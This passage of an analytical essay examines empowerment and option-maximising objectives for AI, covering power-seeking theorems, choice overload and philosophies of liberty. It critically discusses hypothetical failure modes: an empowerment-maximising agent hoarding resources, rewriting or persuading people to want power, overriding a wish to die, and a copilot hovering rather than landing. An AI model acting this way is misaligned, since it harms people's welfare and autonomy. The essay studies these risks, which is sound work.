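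That argument is about what can be built. To show that the altruistic system would also be good for people, Cannell relies on long horizons. Say the woman can spend her savings on a dinner worth 10 to her now, or on a course that will make every later month better by 1. With a monthly discount factor $\gamma$, the course is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in total. This is 9 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, so she should choose the dinner, but 99 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, so she should choose the course. The calculation is the same whether the course teaches cooking, bookkeeping or Portuguese. So under a great many views of what the later benefits are for, a patient enough person does better by investing in later ability than by spending now.

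Cannell generalises this in his replies to comments. Let $w_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $V$ a person's true values, $P$ a measure of power and $f$ a planner that finds the best course of action for whatever total it is given. He claims that

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1} f\Big(\sum_t\gamma^tP(w_t)\Big)\approx f\Big(\sum_t\gamma^tV(w_t)\Big)$$

for a wide class of values. In words, a sufficiently patient planner would do much the same thing whether it was pursuing her power or what she actually wants.

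He uses the same idea to explain why the copilot in Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment hovered when its bonus for empowerment was too large. Hovering keeps the pilot's options open only for the next few seconds. He argues that in a realistic mission, with limited fuel and years of life after touchdown, the most empowering plan would be to land safely.

His other main argument is that people's values change. If each of the woman's tastes has a 10 per cent chance of changing in any year, only about 12 per cent will stay the same for 20 years. Cannell expects the values that diverge most from empowerment to be the most likely to change, and warns that locking them in could be disastrous. He says that errors in predicting values grow with time, so anyone honestly forecasting distant values should spread probability as widely as possible. For a wide class of values, he argues, maximising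 empowerment amounts to planning for that forecast.

The argument about changing values seems partly right. We know little about what the woman will want to cook in 20 years, but we can be fairly confident that she will want to eat and to avoid pain. If we treat everything she could conceivably want as equally likely, we ignore this knowledge.

The argument from horizons is weaker, because people's plans have to diverge eventually. Two people who want a cathedral and a football stadium might both start by saving money, but at some point one of them has to hire a stonemason. Cannell concedes that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, and he would use learned human values for the rest, which explains the "almost" in his title. He also accepts that death limits how far ahead a person's own empowerment can extend, and he expects people to escape this limit by uploading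 their minds to computers. For anyone who remains mortal, it isn't clear that the horizon is ever long enough. (His critics also replied that such an agent might hoard resources on people's behalf or change their values to make them more powerful.)

### What the theorems prove about "most" goals

Claims about convergence often rely on the theorems Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. A small example shows how they work. A traveller can take the left road to a village or the right road to a fork, where each branch ends at a different town. She will stay for good wherever she ends up.

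A reward function can assign three different values, say 3, 2 and 1, to the three places in six ways. The left road is best in the two cases where the village gets the 3, and the right road is best in the four where a town gets it.

The general proof uses swaps like these. If a reward function favours the left road, swapping the village's reward with that of one particular town produces a reward function that favours the right. Each reward function that favours the left road is therefore matched with a different one that favours the right, so at least as many favour the right as the left. By "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues mean at least half of the ways to rearrange any given one, leaving out ties. They prove that most reward functions make it optimal to go where more long-run outcomes are available, provided the larger set of outcomes contains a matching copy of the smaller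 one. For the same reason, most reward functions in Pac-Man make it optimal not to die straight away, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

A later theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the bound from "at least half" to at least three quarters for a toy example. The tendency grows stronger with more such symmetries in the environment. Perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

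These results are about rearrangements of rewards, and nobody has shown that human goals are distributed in the same way. If the traveller's whole family lives in the village, she wants to go left. But in a count of rearrangements, she is outnumbered by imaginary travellers who feel about one of the towns as she feels about the village. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others.

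The theorems also do not show that maximising power is best for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because their measure of power averages over reward functions, while "most" depends on how many reward functions favour an option. Suppose one route is worth 0.6 under nine reward functions and 0 under a tenth, while another is worth 0.5 under each of the nine and 1 under the tenth. The second route has the higher average, 0.55 compared with 0.54, but nine of the ten reward functions favour the first.

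A traveller at a fork in the road can choose between two towns, but she loses that choice once she settles in one. A helper that kept her at the fork to preserve her options would stop her from reaching a town, which was her reason for travelling.

Finally, the theorems apply to agents that act optimally for themselves in worlds with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but people don't act optimally, and a theorem about what an agent would do for itself doesn't show what happens when a helper does it for someone else.

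### A bound on average reward

Myers and colleagues addressed the case of a helper directly in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They believe their Theorem 3.1 to be the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. It states that

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H,\pi_R)}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}(\pi_H,\pi_R).$$

The left side is the effective empowerment of a human with policy $\pi_H$, assisted by a robot with policy $\pi_R$. On the right, $\mathcal{J}$ is the human's average reward over all the reward functions she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses well, and $e$ is about 2.718. If $\beta$ equals $e$ and effective empowerment is 0.25, the average reward must be at least $\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$.

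The theorem rests on four assumptions. The first is that the human is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the total reward she can expect after it. If $\beta$ is 2 and one of two actions has a $Q$ that is higher by 1, she picks that action 88 per cent of the time. If $\beta$ is 0, she picks at random. She may make mistakes, but they must become rarer as the stakes rise. This rules out someone with a persistent bias towards bad actions.

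The discount factor $\gamma$ must be close enough to 1, so the result concerns long horizons. There must also be some pair of policies under which every state can occur. The proof uses this second condition to conclude that in the long run neither the human's present state nor her next action affects which states she visits. This is a reasonable approximation in a video game that keeps restarting, but it fails when a change can't be undone, such as selling a house or dying.

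The most important assumption Myers and colleagues make is that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely, so each state is equally likely to be the one the woman values most. In a world with three states, in which she is fed, hungry or ill, a third of the possible people would most like to be ill. If the designer records eight kinds of illness as separate states, that share rises to eight tenths. The method is supposed to make no assumptions about a person's goal, but its guarantee depends on this very strong one. Myers and colleagues say that the argument also works for other distributions if one adds a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. To calculate the correction, however, a designer would need to know something about what people want.

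The first step of the proof shows that, over a long horizon, an action carries no more information about the distant future than about the person's goal. The action's direct effect fades with time, so it remains informative about the future only because both depend on the goal. For example, a woman who loves her garden is walking towards the back door now and will spend much of next year outside. The second step limits how much her action can reveal about her goal. If all actions were equally good for her, she would choose at random and reveal nothing, so informative behaviour implies that some actions are better for her than others. Myers and colleagues use this to show that the information her action carries about her goal is at most $(\beta/e)^2$ times the square of her average reward, which gives the theorem.

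The second step appears to contain a mistake. Suppose the woman chooses between two buttons and is equally likely to want either. The button she wants is worth 1 to her, the other is worth 0, and $\beta$ is 1. She presses the one she wants 73 per cent of the time, so her average reward is 0.73 and the limit is $(0.73/2.718)^2\approx0.07$. But her choice carries 0.11 units of information about what she wants (in natural logarithms, which the proof uses), which is above the limit. The limit does hold if we replace her average reward with the difference in value between the best and the worst button. That difference is 1 here, which gives a limit of 0.14. But high empowerment would then show only that a lot depends on her choices, which can be true even if she is doing badly.

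Even if the theorem is correct as stated, it concerns an average over possible people. Myers and colleagues themselves give the example of a couple deciding whether to have a child. A child would leave them fewer places to go on holiday, and a helper that averages over everything a couple might want could treat this as a loss, even if this particular couple wants a child.

A lower bound also doesn't ensure that the robot policy with the most empowerment is the one with the most reward. Suppose again that $\beta$ is 2.718, so that average reward must be at least the square root of empowerment. One robot gives people an empowerment of 0.25 and an average reward of 0.55. Another gives them an empowerment of 0.09 and an average reward of 0.9. Both satisfy the theorem, since the square roots of their empowerments are 0.5 and 0.3. A designer who chose by empowerment would pick the first robot,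 and people would be much worse off on average. The theorem would still rule out a robot that gives people high empowerment and almost no reward.

### When the substitution holds

Together, these arguments make options a fair substitute for welfare under four conditions. The first is that the person chooses competently. The menu argument assumes that she always picks the best dish, and its guarantee fails if she doesn't. If she picks at random, adding a dish worth 2 to a menu with one dish worth 8 lowers the expected value of her meal from 8 to 5. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power partly relaxes this condition because it allows for people's mistakes.

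She also needs time to use what she gains. If she is hungry tonight, dinner will help her more than cooking lessons, and a course that takes ten years to repay its cost is a bad investment for most people aged 90. The argument from long horizons therefore works best for people who are young, healthy and already have their basic needs met.

The argument also requires that the person's gains not come at other people's expense. The menu argument doesn't account for where the extra dishes come from, and a larger menu for her might mean a smaller one for her neighbour. This is a greater concern when an agent increases her power, because having power often means having more of it than someone else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and an agent that did so on one person's behalf would harm those others just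 as much. Myers and colleagues assume a single human in their analysis and warn designers to be careful about whom they empower.

The last condition is that people might eventually use their options. A spare key that someone never uses was still worth having if there was a real chance she would get locked out, and Ahn and Sarver require only that a person might choose an option for it to be worth adding. But a key she would never use, whatever happened, does nothing for her welfare, and neither do savings that an assistant builds up for her and never lets her spend.

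## How more options can leave a person worse off

Few people always pick the best option, compare every option without effort and don't mind what they turn down. An extra option can't harm someone who does, but it can confuse or tempt most people, or change what others expect of them. An agent that protects people's options may also discourage them from using any. Defenders of option-maximising objectives have replies to all of these objections, and some of the replies are good.

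### Too many jams

In 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published an experiment from a Californian grocery store. Their tasting table displayed 24 jams at some hours and 6 at others, and shoppers who stopped received a coupon for a dollar off any jar. The larger display attracted 60 per cent of passers-by and the smaller one 40 per cent. But the British Psychological Society reports that 30 per cent of shoppers who stopped at the smaller one bought a jar, compared with 3 per cent at the larger. This means that about 12 per cent of everyone who walked past the smaller display bought jam, compared with about 2 per cent for the larger.

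Iyengar and Lepper's experiment with chocolates is better evidence about welfare than their experiment with jam, because a shopper who leaves without jam may be no worse off. People who chose from 30 chocolates were less satisfied with the one they ate than people who chose from 6.

Benjamin Scheibehenne and his colleagues mostly failed to find the effect in a series of experiments, and they pointed out that shops with more choice tend to do better. In 2010, Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 published and unpublished experiments, with about 5,000 participants in total. The average effect of a larger menu was 0.02 standard deviations, practically zero. Collins (2014) wrote in *Not the jam study again* that it was time to retire the jam story or heavily qualify it.

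But the results of the 50 experiments varied widely, so an average near zero could mean that large menus help in some situations and harm in others. In 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results to find out why they differed. Large menus were more likely to cause overload when the options were hard to compare, when the task was difficult (because of time pressure, for example), when people didn't know what they liked, and when they had to choose something instead of just browsing. After allowing for these factors, the researchers found a reliable overload effect. Many of the experiments were designed to produce or prevent overload, so they are better evidence of when it happens than of how common it is.

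Someone who favours maximising options can reply that an assistant could prevent most of this harm without removing any of them. For example, three hundred recipes don't burden a woman who knows she wants lentils and can search for them.

People's liking for large menus is a poor guide to whether those menus help them. The display of 24 jams drew the bigger crowd, and in 2003 Nicola Bown and colleagues reported a "lure of choice", in which people prefer to keep a choice open even when it doesn't help them. Savage (2024), in *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon*, recommended a plan to repeat that work. If the effect is real, an assistant can't assume a longer menu is good for someone just because she asked for it.

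### The best size for a menu

Heitzig and Potham include a kind of overload in individual power, their measure of how many goals a person could reliably attain. The earlier example, where nine buttons were better than a hundred, is one case of a general formula.

Suppose a robot can offer a woman any number $k$ of dishes, each of which is a possible goal. When she looks for the dish she wants, it attracts her with weight $e^{\beta}$ and every other dish attracts her with weight 1, so a higher $\beta$ means that she chooses more accurately. Her chance of getting the dish she wants is

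$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}.$$

This chance is the same for each of the $k$ goals. Her individual power is therefore

$$I(k)=\log_2 k+\zeta\log_2 e^{\beta}-\zeta\log_2\left(e^{\beta}+k-1\right),$$

where $\zeta$ sets how much the measure favours reliable goals over unreliable ones. Adding a dish raises the first term and lowers the last. The two effects balance when $1/k=\zeta/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, which gives

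$$k^*=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

If $\beta$ and $\zeta$ are both 2, the best size is 6.4, or six in whole dishes.

| Dishes on the menu | Chance of getting the one she wants | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 24 | 24% | 0.50 | 4.58 |

A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many dishes as it could.

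The match with the six jams is a coincidence, since the best menu would have 13 dishes if $\zeta$ were 1.5 and three if $\zeta$ were 3. Heitzig and Potham's simulated diner also differs from Iyengar and Lepper's customers because she always picks something and never regrets it. She does pick the wrong dish more often as the menu grows. With six dishes she picks the wrong one four times in ten, which would be bad for someone who always wants the same dish.

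More usefully, the theory lets $\beta$ depend on the situation, which gives the robot a reason to make choices easier. If sorting the menu raised $\beta$ from 2 to 3, the best size would rise from 6 dishes to 19. This fits what Chernev and his colleagues found about options that are hard to compare. A measure that includes people's mistakes can therefore fix overload if the designer has a reasonable model of how people choose.

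### Temptation

Economists usually assume that an option nobody takes does no harm. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer dropped this assumption in *Temptation and Self-Control*, published in 2001. In their model, each dish $x$ has a value $u(x)$, which is how good it is by the person's own calm judgement, and a pull $v(x)$, which is how strongly it tempts her when it is in front of her. A menu $A$ is worth

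$$W(A)=\max_{x\in A}\left[u(x)+v(x)\right]-\max_{y\in A}v(y).$$

A diner picks the dish with the highest sum of value and pull, where pull is how strongly the dish tempts her. Her welfare is that sum minus the pull of the most tempting dish on the menu, so when she resists a more tempting dish, she is worse off than if she had eaten the same meal without the temptation.

Suppose that at midnight soup has a value of 8 and no pull for someone, while crisps have a value of 3 and a pull of 4. Soup alone is worth 8 to her. If there are also crisps in the cupboard, she compares 8 with $3+4=7$ and still eats the soup, but the menu is worth $8-4=4$. If the pull of the crisps were 6, she would compare 8 with $3+6=9$ and eat the crisps, and the menu would be worth $9-6=3$, the same as crisps alone.

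The number of options rises from one to two in both cases. Effective empowerment doesn't change when she resists, since her dinner is soup either way. An assistant that recorded her behaviour would conclude that the crisps were harmless, although she would have paid to have them out of the house.

Extra options can take effort to evaluate as well as to resist. In his 2008 essay *Harmful Options*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that an ideal reasoner can simply ignore a bad option, but points out that a limited one spends effort evaluating it. For example, anybody could write an unbeatable chess program if the only legal move were always the winning one, because the program would have no other moves to consider.

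An easy option can also spoil a hard one. A commenter on Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* said that barely winning a difficult video game feels far better than winning with a bonus that makes the player invincible. He wanted people to have something left to strive for. An option-maximising agent would offer the bonus, since the player is free to decline it.

If willpower and motivation count as abilities, an assistant could count the loss when temptation exhausts a person, but only if resisting the crisps leaves her unable to do something else. If resisting them only makes her evening less pleasant, no measure of what she can do will include that loss.

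### Promises, invitations and excuses

Some options harm the person who has them because other people know about them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that companies have a legal right to be sued. This right helps them because lenders and customers will deal with a company only if they can hold it to its promises. Schelling also wrote about people who make it harder to act on their own later wishes, for example by putting the alarm clock across the bedroom.

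Defenders of maximising options can handle these cases well. A borrower who gives up the option of not repaying gains all the options that the loan makes possible. Her options depend partly on what lenders will do, so an agent that models lenders' behaviour and plans far enough ahead will help her sign the contract.

In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), Gerald Dworkin argued that having a choice makes people responsible for how they use it. Once parents can test for a disability before birth, for example, others may blame them for having a disabled child. David Velleman made a related point in *Against the Right to Die* (1992). A person who hasn't been invited to dinner is absent by default, but once she is invited, she can be absent only by refusing. Velleman applied this to euthanasia, arguing that having the option might leave a patient feeling that she has to justify staying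 alive.

A designer could try to capture this loss by treating staying away uninvited and staying away after refusing as different outcomes. The invitation would then remove one outcome and add two, so the count would still go up. Giving the removed outcome more weight could reverse the result, but the designer would have to decide how much it matters to have something without asking for it.

Neither philosopher thought that fewer options are generally better. Whether an offer helps more than it hurts depends on who receives it and what she wants. An invitation, for example, is good news for someone who wants to come. An agent that ignores what people want can't tell that guest from one who would rather not have been invited.

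### Drugs and staircases

Other options are harmful because people take them. Critics of Cannell's proposal cited fences on staircases and limits on the sale of dangerous drugs, which most people approve of even though they remove options. Cannell replied that these restrictions increase empowerment in the long run, because an injury or an addiction removes far more options than the restrictions do. By the same reasoning, someone can empower herself by giving up future access to an addictive drug.

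Suppose a drug would give a woman nine options this year instead of eight, which would raise her score by 0.17 bits. If she became addicted, she would have two options instead of eight in each of the next ten years, a total loss of 20 bits. An agent that added up the bits would keep the drug from her if the chance of addiction exceeded about 0.85 per cent.

Cannell's critics reply that the agent needs to know this chance, and empowerment doesn't supply it. Empowerment doesn't account for people's mistakes, so it counts the drug as an extra option with no risk. To reach Cannell's answer, the agent needs a model of human irrationality, and the critics think building one is most of the difficulty of aligning AI with human values.

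Cannell thinks it is usually a mistake to model irrationality. He says a child may not understand what a fence is for, but the agent does, so it should rely on its own better picture of the world. However, to justify the fence, the agent has to predict that the child's behaviour will lead to a fall, as well as know that a fall would be dangerous.

His critics may exaggerate how hard the prediction is, though. The agent can forecast addiction by looking up how many people who try the drug become addicted. It doesn't need to separate what people want from how they err, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be done from behaviour alone.

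Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to make forecasts of this kind, although they offer no formal analysis. It would weigh the power a person gains from having something dangerous against the power she might lose later, and would provide it only if she would most probably not harm herself. This deals with addiction, but it means the robot decides what to keep from an adult by predicting what she would do with it, which is a large part of what people dislike about paternalism. The robot still differs from an assistant that pursues welfare, because it counts only a loss of power as harm. If crisps made the woman miserable without reducing her power, it would have no reason to withhold them.

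### Options that nobody gets to use

The hovering copilot that Du and colleagues trained kept the pilot from landing. Charlie Steiner, commenting on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argued more generally that an AI designed only to make a person powerful would try to stop her from using that power, because she might use it up. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed that such a system would have people accumulate resources and never spend them.

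For example, a woman who has saved enough for any one of eight holidays has 3 bits of choice each month until she travels, and 0 afterwards. Over a year, an agent that adds up the monthly scores gets 15 bits if she travels after five months and 36 if she never travels, and in no month does it score higher if she travels than if she waits.

People also give up options on purpose, because pursuing one goal seriously often means being less able to pursue others. Another commenter mentioned tourists who board a submarine and protesters who let someone tie them to a tree. The couple who would have fewer holidays with a child face the same trade-off. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* treats such conflicts between pursuing a goal and keeping options as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment.

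Cannell answers that much spending converts one kind of power into another. An evening out with friends turns money into friendships, and the submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. He concedes that eating an expensive meal alone at home does trade long-term power for pleasure, and he would use learned human values to cover such cases. He also suggests giving the agent a discount rate that matches the human one. The commenter with the submarine replies that no time horizon is safe, because a short one produces hovering and a long one produces hoarding.

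The conversion argument works in some cases, but for odd reasons. Having a child can bring parents friends, skills and help in old age. But an agent that approved of the child only when those gains exceeded the lost holidays would still misunderstand why the couple wanted one.

Individual power offers a better defence, because it depends on what the robot itself will do. If the robot would stop the woman from booking any holiday, her chance of attaining each one is zero, so it can't protect her options by blocking every booking. But as long as waiting has little downside, every holiday stays attainable while the money is in the bank. The robot therefore still has a reason to encourage her to wait, for example by mentioning interest rates whenever she looks at a brochure.

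### Changing what a person wants

An agent could avoid the conflict over spending by making her want to save. Steiner argued that an AI maximising his empowerment would have an incentive to persuade or rewrite him into wanting power for its own sake, whatever he had wanted before. He compared changes in people's values to water running downhill, which sometimes stops in a nearby pond but often reaches the sea and then keeps no trace of its source.

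Byrnes couldn't see how an empowerment formula would distinguish between two ways an AI might get a person more resources. The AI might spend Monday gathering resources and hand them over on Tuesday, which would be good. Or it might spend Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, so that she gathers more resources herself from Tuesday onwards, which would be bad.

Cannell has three replies in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* and its comments:

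- A system more capable than people would find it easier to create wealth for someone than to turn her into a better creator of wealth.
- It can't empower a person without preserving her identity, so it can't change her too much.
- Power serves any long-term aim, so the system has no reason to replace the aims she has.

The first reply assumes that persuasion is difficult, but Cannell describes using clever words to steer people towards empowerment as an easy early gain. Steiner answered the second reply by saying that identity would only constrain the search, so the system would look for the most powerful being that still passed as him. Cannell qualifies the third by admitting that the system may have an incentive to change how patient people are. This is a large exception, because many ordinary choices depend on patience, such as whether to spend savings on a dinner or a course. He also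 accepts that optimising only for empowerment might eventually remove some human values, though not most.

The disagreement was sharpest over the wish to die. A commenter asked what the system would do if, after 500 years of a full life, she decided she wanted to die. Death reduces empowerment to nothing, so Cannell accepted that a system serving only her empowerment would never favour her death, and he thought this was right. He argued that if a tumour made a cheerful man suicidal, the man's earlier self would want someone to intervene, and that most suicidal people would rather have their suffering end than die, if that were possible.

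This is a strong argument about the man with the tumour. But it relies on what he wants, or would want if he were well, and an option-maximising objective was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. It also doesn't apply to someone whose settled view has never changed.

Individual power avoids part of the problem. Since the robot doesn't consider which goals a person actually has, it would gain nothing by replacing one goal on its list with another. It would gain from making her choose more accurately, since a higher $\beta$ makes every goal more attainable. Heitzig and Potham hope that this will lead it to teach people useful skills. The same incentive would favour discouraging her from falling in love, if people in love make careless decisions. A change that makes her more effective raises the measure by the same amount whether or not she would have agreed to it.

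### Asking before acting

Some commands are mistakes, and acting on one may permanently remove options. Heitzig and Potham show that a robot guided by individual power would sometimes ask for confirmation. In their example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and at each step she gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$. The robot commits in advance to a number $k$ and acts once she has given an order and confirmed it $k-1$ times in a row. If she contradicts herself, they start again.

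She gives $k$ correct answers in a row with probability $p=(1-\epsilon)^k$ and $k$ wrong ones with probability $\epsilon^k$. Otherwise, with probability $q=1-p-\epsilon^k$, the exchange restarts. Each step also discounts the result by $\gamma_h$, because she would rather have it sooner. Adding up the chances of success in the first round, the second round and so on gives her capability for attaining the goal:

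$$C=\gamma_h^k p\left(1+\gamma_h^k q+(\gamma_h^k q)^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\gamma_h^k\,p}{1-\gamma_h^k\,q}.$$

The table shows the results for a patient person ($\gamma_h=0.99$) who makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time.

| Confirmations | Chance that the robot does the wrong thing | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.891 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.958 |

One confirmation is best, because a second takes more time and removes little extra risk. As mistakes become more common, the best number rises and then falls. With these settings, it is two if she errs 30 per cent of the time but one if she errs 48 per cent of the time, because she then too often fails to confirm a correct order. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation.

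The delay also depends on how patient the person is. If $\gamma_h$ were 0.9, the robot would act at once. In their earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham note that the robot would ask for more confirmations the more patient she is. The number grows slowly, reaching two when $\gamma_h$ is 0.999, so the delay is much milder than hovering. The example also assumes that the robot cares only about her present power. If it cared about her future power too, it would have another reason to delay an irreversible act, because she can still change her mind until it obeys. But it would have to obey eventually, since she can't attain her goal if the robot never acts on it.

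The calculation assumes that a mistake in her first answer doesn't make a mistake in her second more likely. That is reasonable for a mistyped word, but not for someone who agrees to every question out of habit. It also fails for someone selling her house because of a false belief about its value, since she will still hold that belief when the robot asks again, and for someone who orders crisps at midnight and regrets it every morning, since she would confirm the order.

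## Liberty as a means, a necessary condition and a good in itself

An extra option can make someone worse off by tempting or overloading them. Whether an agent should remove such an option depends on why liberty matters, and people who value liberty give three reasons.

"Liberty" here means having options and controlling which of them comes about. Some say it is useful because people who choose for themselves usually end up with more of whatever makes life good. Others say it is necessary for a good life but not sufficient. Still others say it is good in itself, so that more of it makes a life better in one respect even if nothing else changes.

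### Useful for living well

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may force a person to do something only to protect other people. "His own good, whether physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*). Mill took utility to be the final test of every moral question, so he said he would not rely on any right that holds whatever the consequences, even though his principle sounds like one.

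Much of Mill's case for liberty is about the consequences of interfering. He argued that people usually know their own good best, and that society finds out which ways of life work by letting people try them. He also argued that judgement, like muscle, grows stronger only with use, so people get worse at deciding when others decide everything for them.

For the designer of an AI agent, the weakness of these arguments is that they could stop being true. An assistant that has recorded a woman's meals for ten years might predict better than she can which dinner she will be glad she ate. The argument about exercise would still hold, because she would lose practice if the assistant chose for her, but it supports leaving her only enough decisions to maintain her judgement.

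### Necessary for a good life

Mill also thought that choosing is part of living well. He called individuality one of the elements of well-being, and in a passage Wall quotes in *Autonomy and Options*, he said that a person's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode". An assistant that chooses for the woman can't give her this, however good its choices are.

Suppose she tells the assistant to make all her decisions from now on. She chose this, but it isn't clear that the life that follows is still her own. Mill faced the same problem with Mormon polygamy. He accepted that women entered it freely, yet described it as riveting chains on half the community. Wall resolves the tension by treating autonomy as something a person must keep exercising, so a single free choice to give it up doesn't make the rest of her life autonomous. He adds that autonomous people must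 still be able to bind themselves to some extent, as people do when they marry as equals.

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives the fullest account of liberty as a necessary condition. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists Raz's three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence, by which he means freedom from coercion and manipulation.

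Raz illustrates an inadequate range of options with a man who has fallen into a pit. The man has enough food to survive but can decide only such things as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. If he chooses each hour of a 16-hour day whether to scratch his left ear, his right ear or neither, he has $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, possible days (25 bits of choice), but he still can't lead a life of his own.

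Wall thinks an adequate range of options is too modest an aim. If someone already has adequate options and we could add another that would engage them, their autonomy gives us a reason to add it. But Wall also rejects maximising the number and variety of options, because a person who must always have as many as possible could never commit to anything, and some options draw people away from plans they care about.

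How much an option matters to someone also depends on their past. Wall describes a man who has organised his life around his family farm. If the market drives such farms out of business, he loses an option he needs to continue the life he chose. An agent that counted options would exchange the farm for two jobs in town, because he would then have one more option than before.

Raz's most controversial claim is that autonomy has value only when people use it in pursuit of the good. *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (2009) notes that he still considers autonomy good in itself. The two claims are compatible, because something can be good in itself but only under certain conditions. Enjoyment, for example, might be good in itself except when it is enjoyment of someone else's pain. On Raz's view, a person gains nothing from having freely chosen a worthless life, and removing a bad option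 need not make her autonomy less valuable.

*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that Raz went too far on both points. Wall likewise argues that some people need access to bad options to have an adequate range of options. A possible reason is that some good choices depend on bad alternatives. For example, a person earns little credit for keeping a secret if she had no chance to reveal it.

Raz also thought liberty necessary only in some societies. Thomas Nagel explained in the London Review of Books that Raz doesn't believe a good life requires the freedom of choice that modern liberal cultures offer in work, art and private life. A person may flourish without choosing her trade or marriage where custom settles them, but she can't prosper without autonomy in a society built around choice. The argument is therefore a fragile protection against powerful agents. If they rearranged society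 so that people did well without deciding much, liberty might no longer be necessary in Raz's sense, and his argument alone wouldn't show what was wrong with the change.

### Good in itself

*The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value* (Pellegrino, 2014) compares two communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, where he agrees with the official doctrine and never feels coerced. Rose lives in New York, where she could have been almost anything and devotes her free time to the Communist Party. Both live exactly as they want to. Many people still think Rose has the better life, and the only relevant difference seems to be that she had alternatives.

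In *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987), the philosopher Thomas Hurka explained why alternatives might matter for their own sake. Someone who picks one of ten options is responsible both for doing it and for leaving the other nine undone, while someone with a single option is responsible only for doing it. The first person has settled more about the world by her own decision, and Hurka thinks this kind of agency is good in itself. Taken literally, though, the argument also implies that Rose deserves credit for rejecting options that nobody would want.

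The freedom to read is valuable partly because reading is valuable. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Ian Carter (2021) says that freedom also has what he calls non-specific value. This is the value a person's freedom has simply as freedom, whatever her particular options are worth, and it depends on how much freedom she has. This is why his physical measure of freedom leaves out the value of the options.

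Non-specific value can be instrumental. Money, for example, is worth having before someone decides what to buy, but it would be worthless if she could never buy anything. Pellegrino reads Hurka as defending freedom as an end and Carter as mainly defending its non-specific instrumental value. Carter's argument could therefore justify an agent that widens options without judging them, even if liberty isn't good in itself.

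In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Amartya Sen compares fasting with starving. Two people may eat equally little and be in the same physical condition, but one could have eaten and the other couldn't. Sen points out that a person is fasting only if she has the option of eating. The unused option therefore changes what she is doing, so an account of her life that recorded only her meals wouldn't show whether she was fasting or starving.

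The example doesn't show that the option would be worth having if fasting were pointless. Pellegrino argues that liberty has no value of its own and instead allows other things to have theirs, or increases it. He compares three lives:

- Ludwig is a brilliant pianist whose family put him in front of a piano at five and who never considered another life.
- Franz, the son of poor peasants, came to the violin late and by his own choice. He is less gifted than Ludwig but became a celebrated performer.
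- Wolfgang moved freely from one bizarre project to another, failed at all of them and lives on welfare payments.

Pellegrino ranks Franz first, Ludwig second and Wolfgang last, and claims that people who give freedom independent value can't accept this ranking. He says they would have to rank Wolfgang level with Franz and above Ludwig. But this follows only if freedom outweighs everything else. If freedom is worth 3, Franz's music 7 and Ludwig's music 8, then Franz's life scores 10, Ludwig's 8 and Wolfgang's 3, which matches Pellegrino's ranking.

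Pellegrino's better objection concerns large numbers of worthless options. Suppose one menu has a single option worth 10, and another has $n$ options worth nothing. If freedom adds $\log_2 n$ to a menu's value, the second menu beats the first once it has more than 1,024 options. Pellegrino calls this the "liberal repugnant conclusion". A defender of freedom's intrinsic value can avoid it by limiting how much freedom can add. With a limit of 5, no number of worthless options would outweigh the good one. Option-maximising objectives usually have no such limit. They also usually have no separate term for how good the options are, so a limit alone would not make them favour the menu with the good option.

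### The welfarist reply

Welfarists hold that nothing matters in the end except how well people's lives go for them. They can accept that Rose is better off than Vasilij and still deny that her alternatives were good in themselves. Rose has heard the other side, and if she loses her faith in communism she can leave the party. In the example she will never need to, but people judge it with instincts formed on real lives, where nobody can be sure of that. Similarly, a woman who is fasting can stop if she feels faint, and she probably has a reason for fasting that makes the hunger bearable.

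We can test this reply with a case that removes the benefits. John Locke imagined a man who is carried in his sleep into a locked room with a friend he has longed to see, and who enjoys the company so much that he stays willingly. If he never tries the door and never hears about the lock, it is hard to say what he has lost. If liberty is good in itself, his evening would have been better with the door unlocked, and I find that much less obvious than the judgement about Rose.

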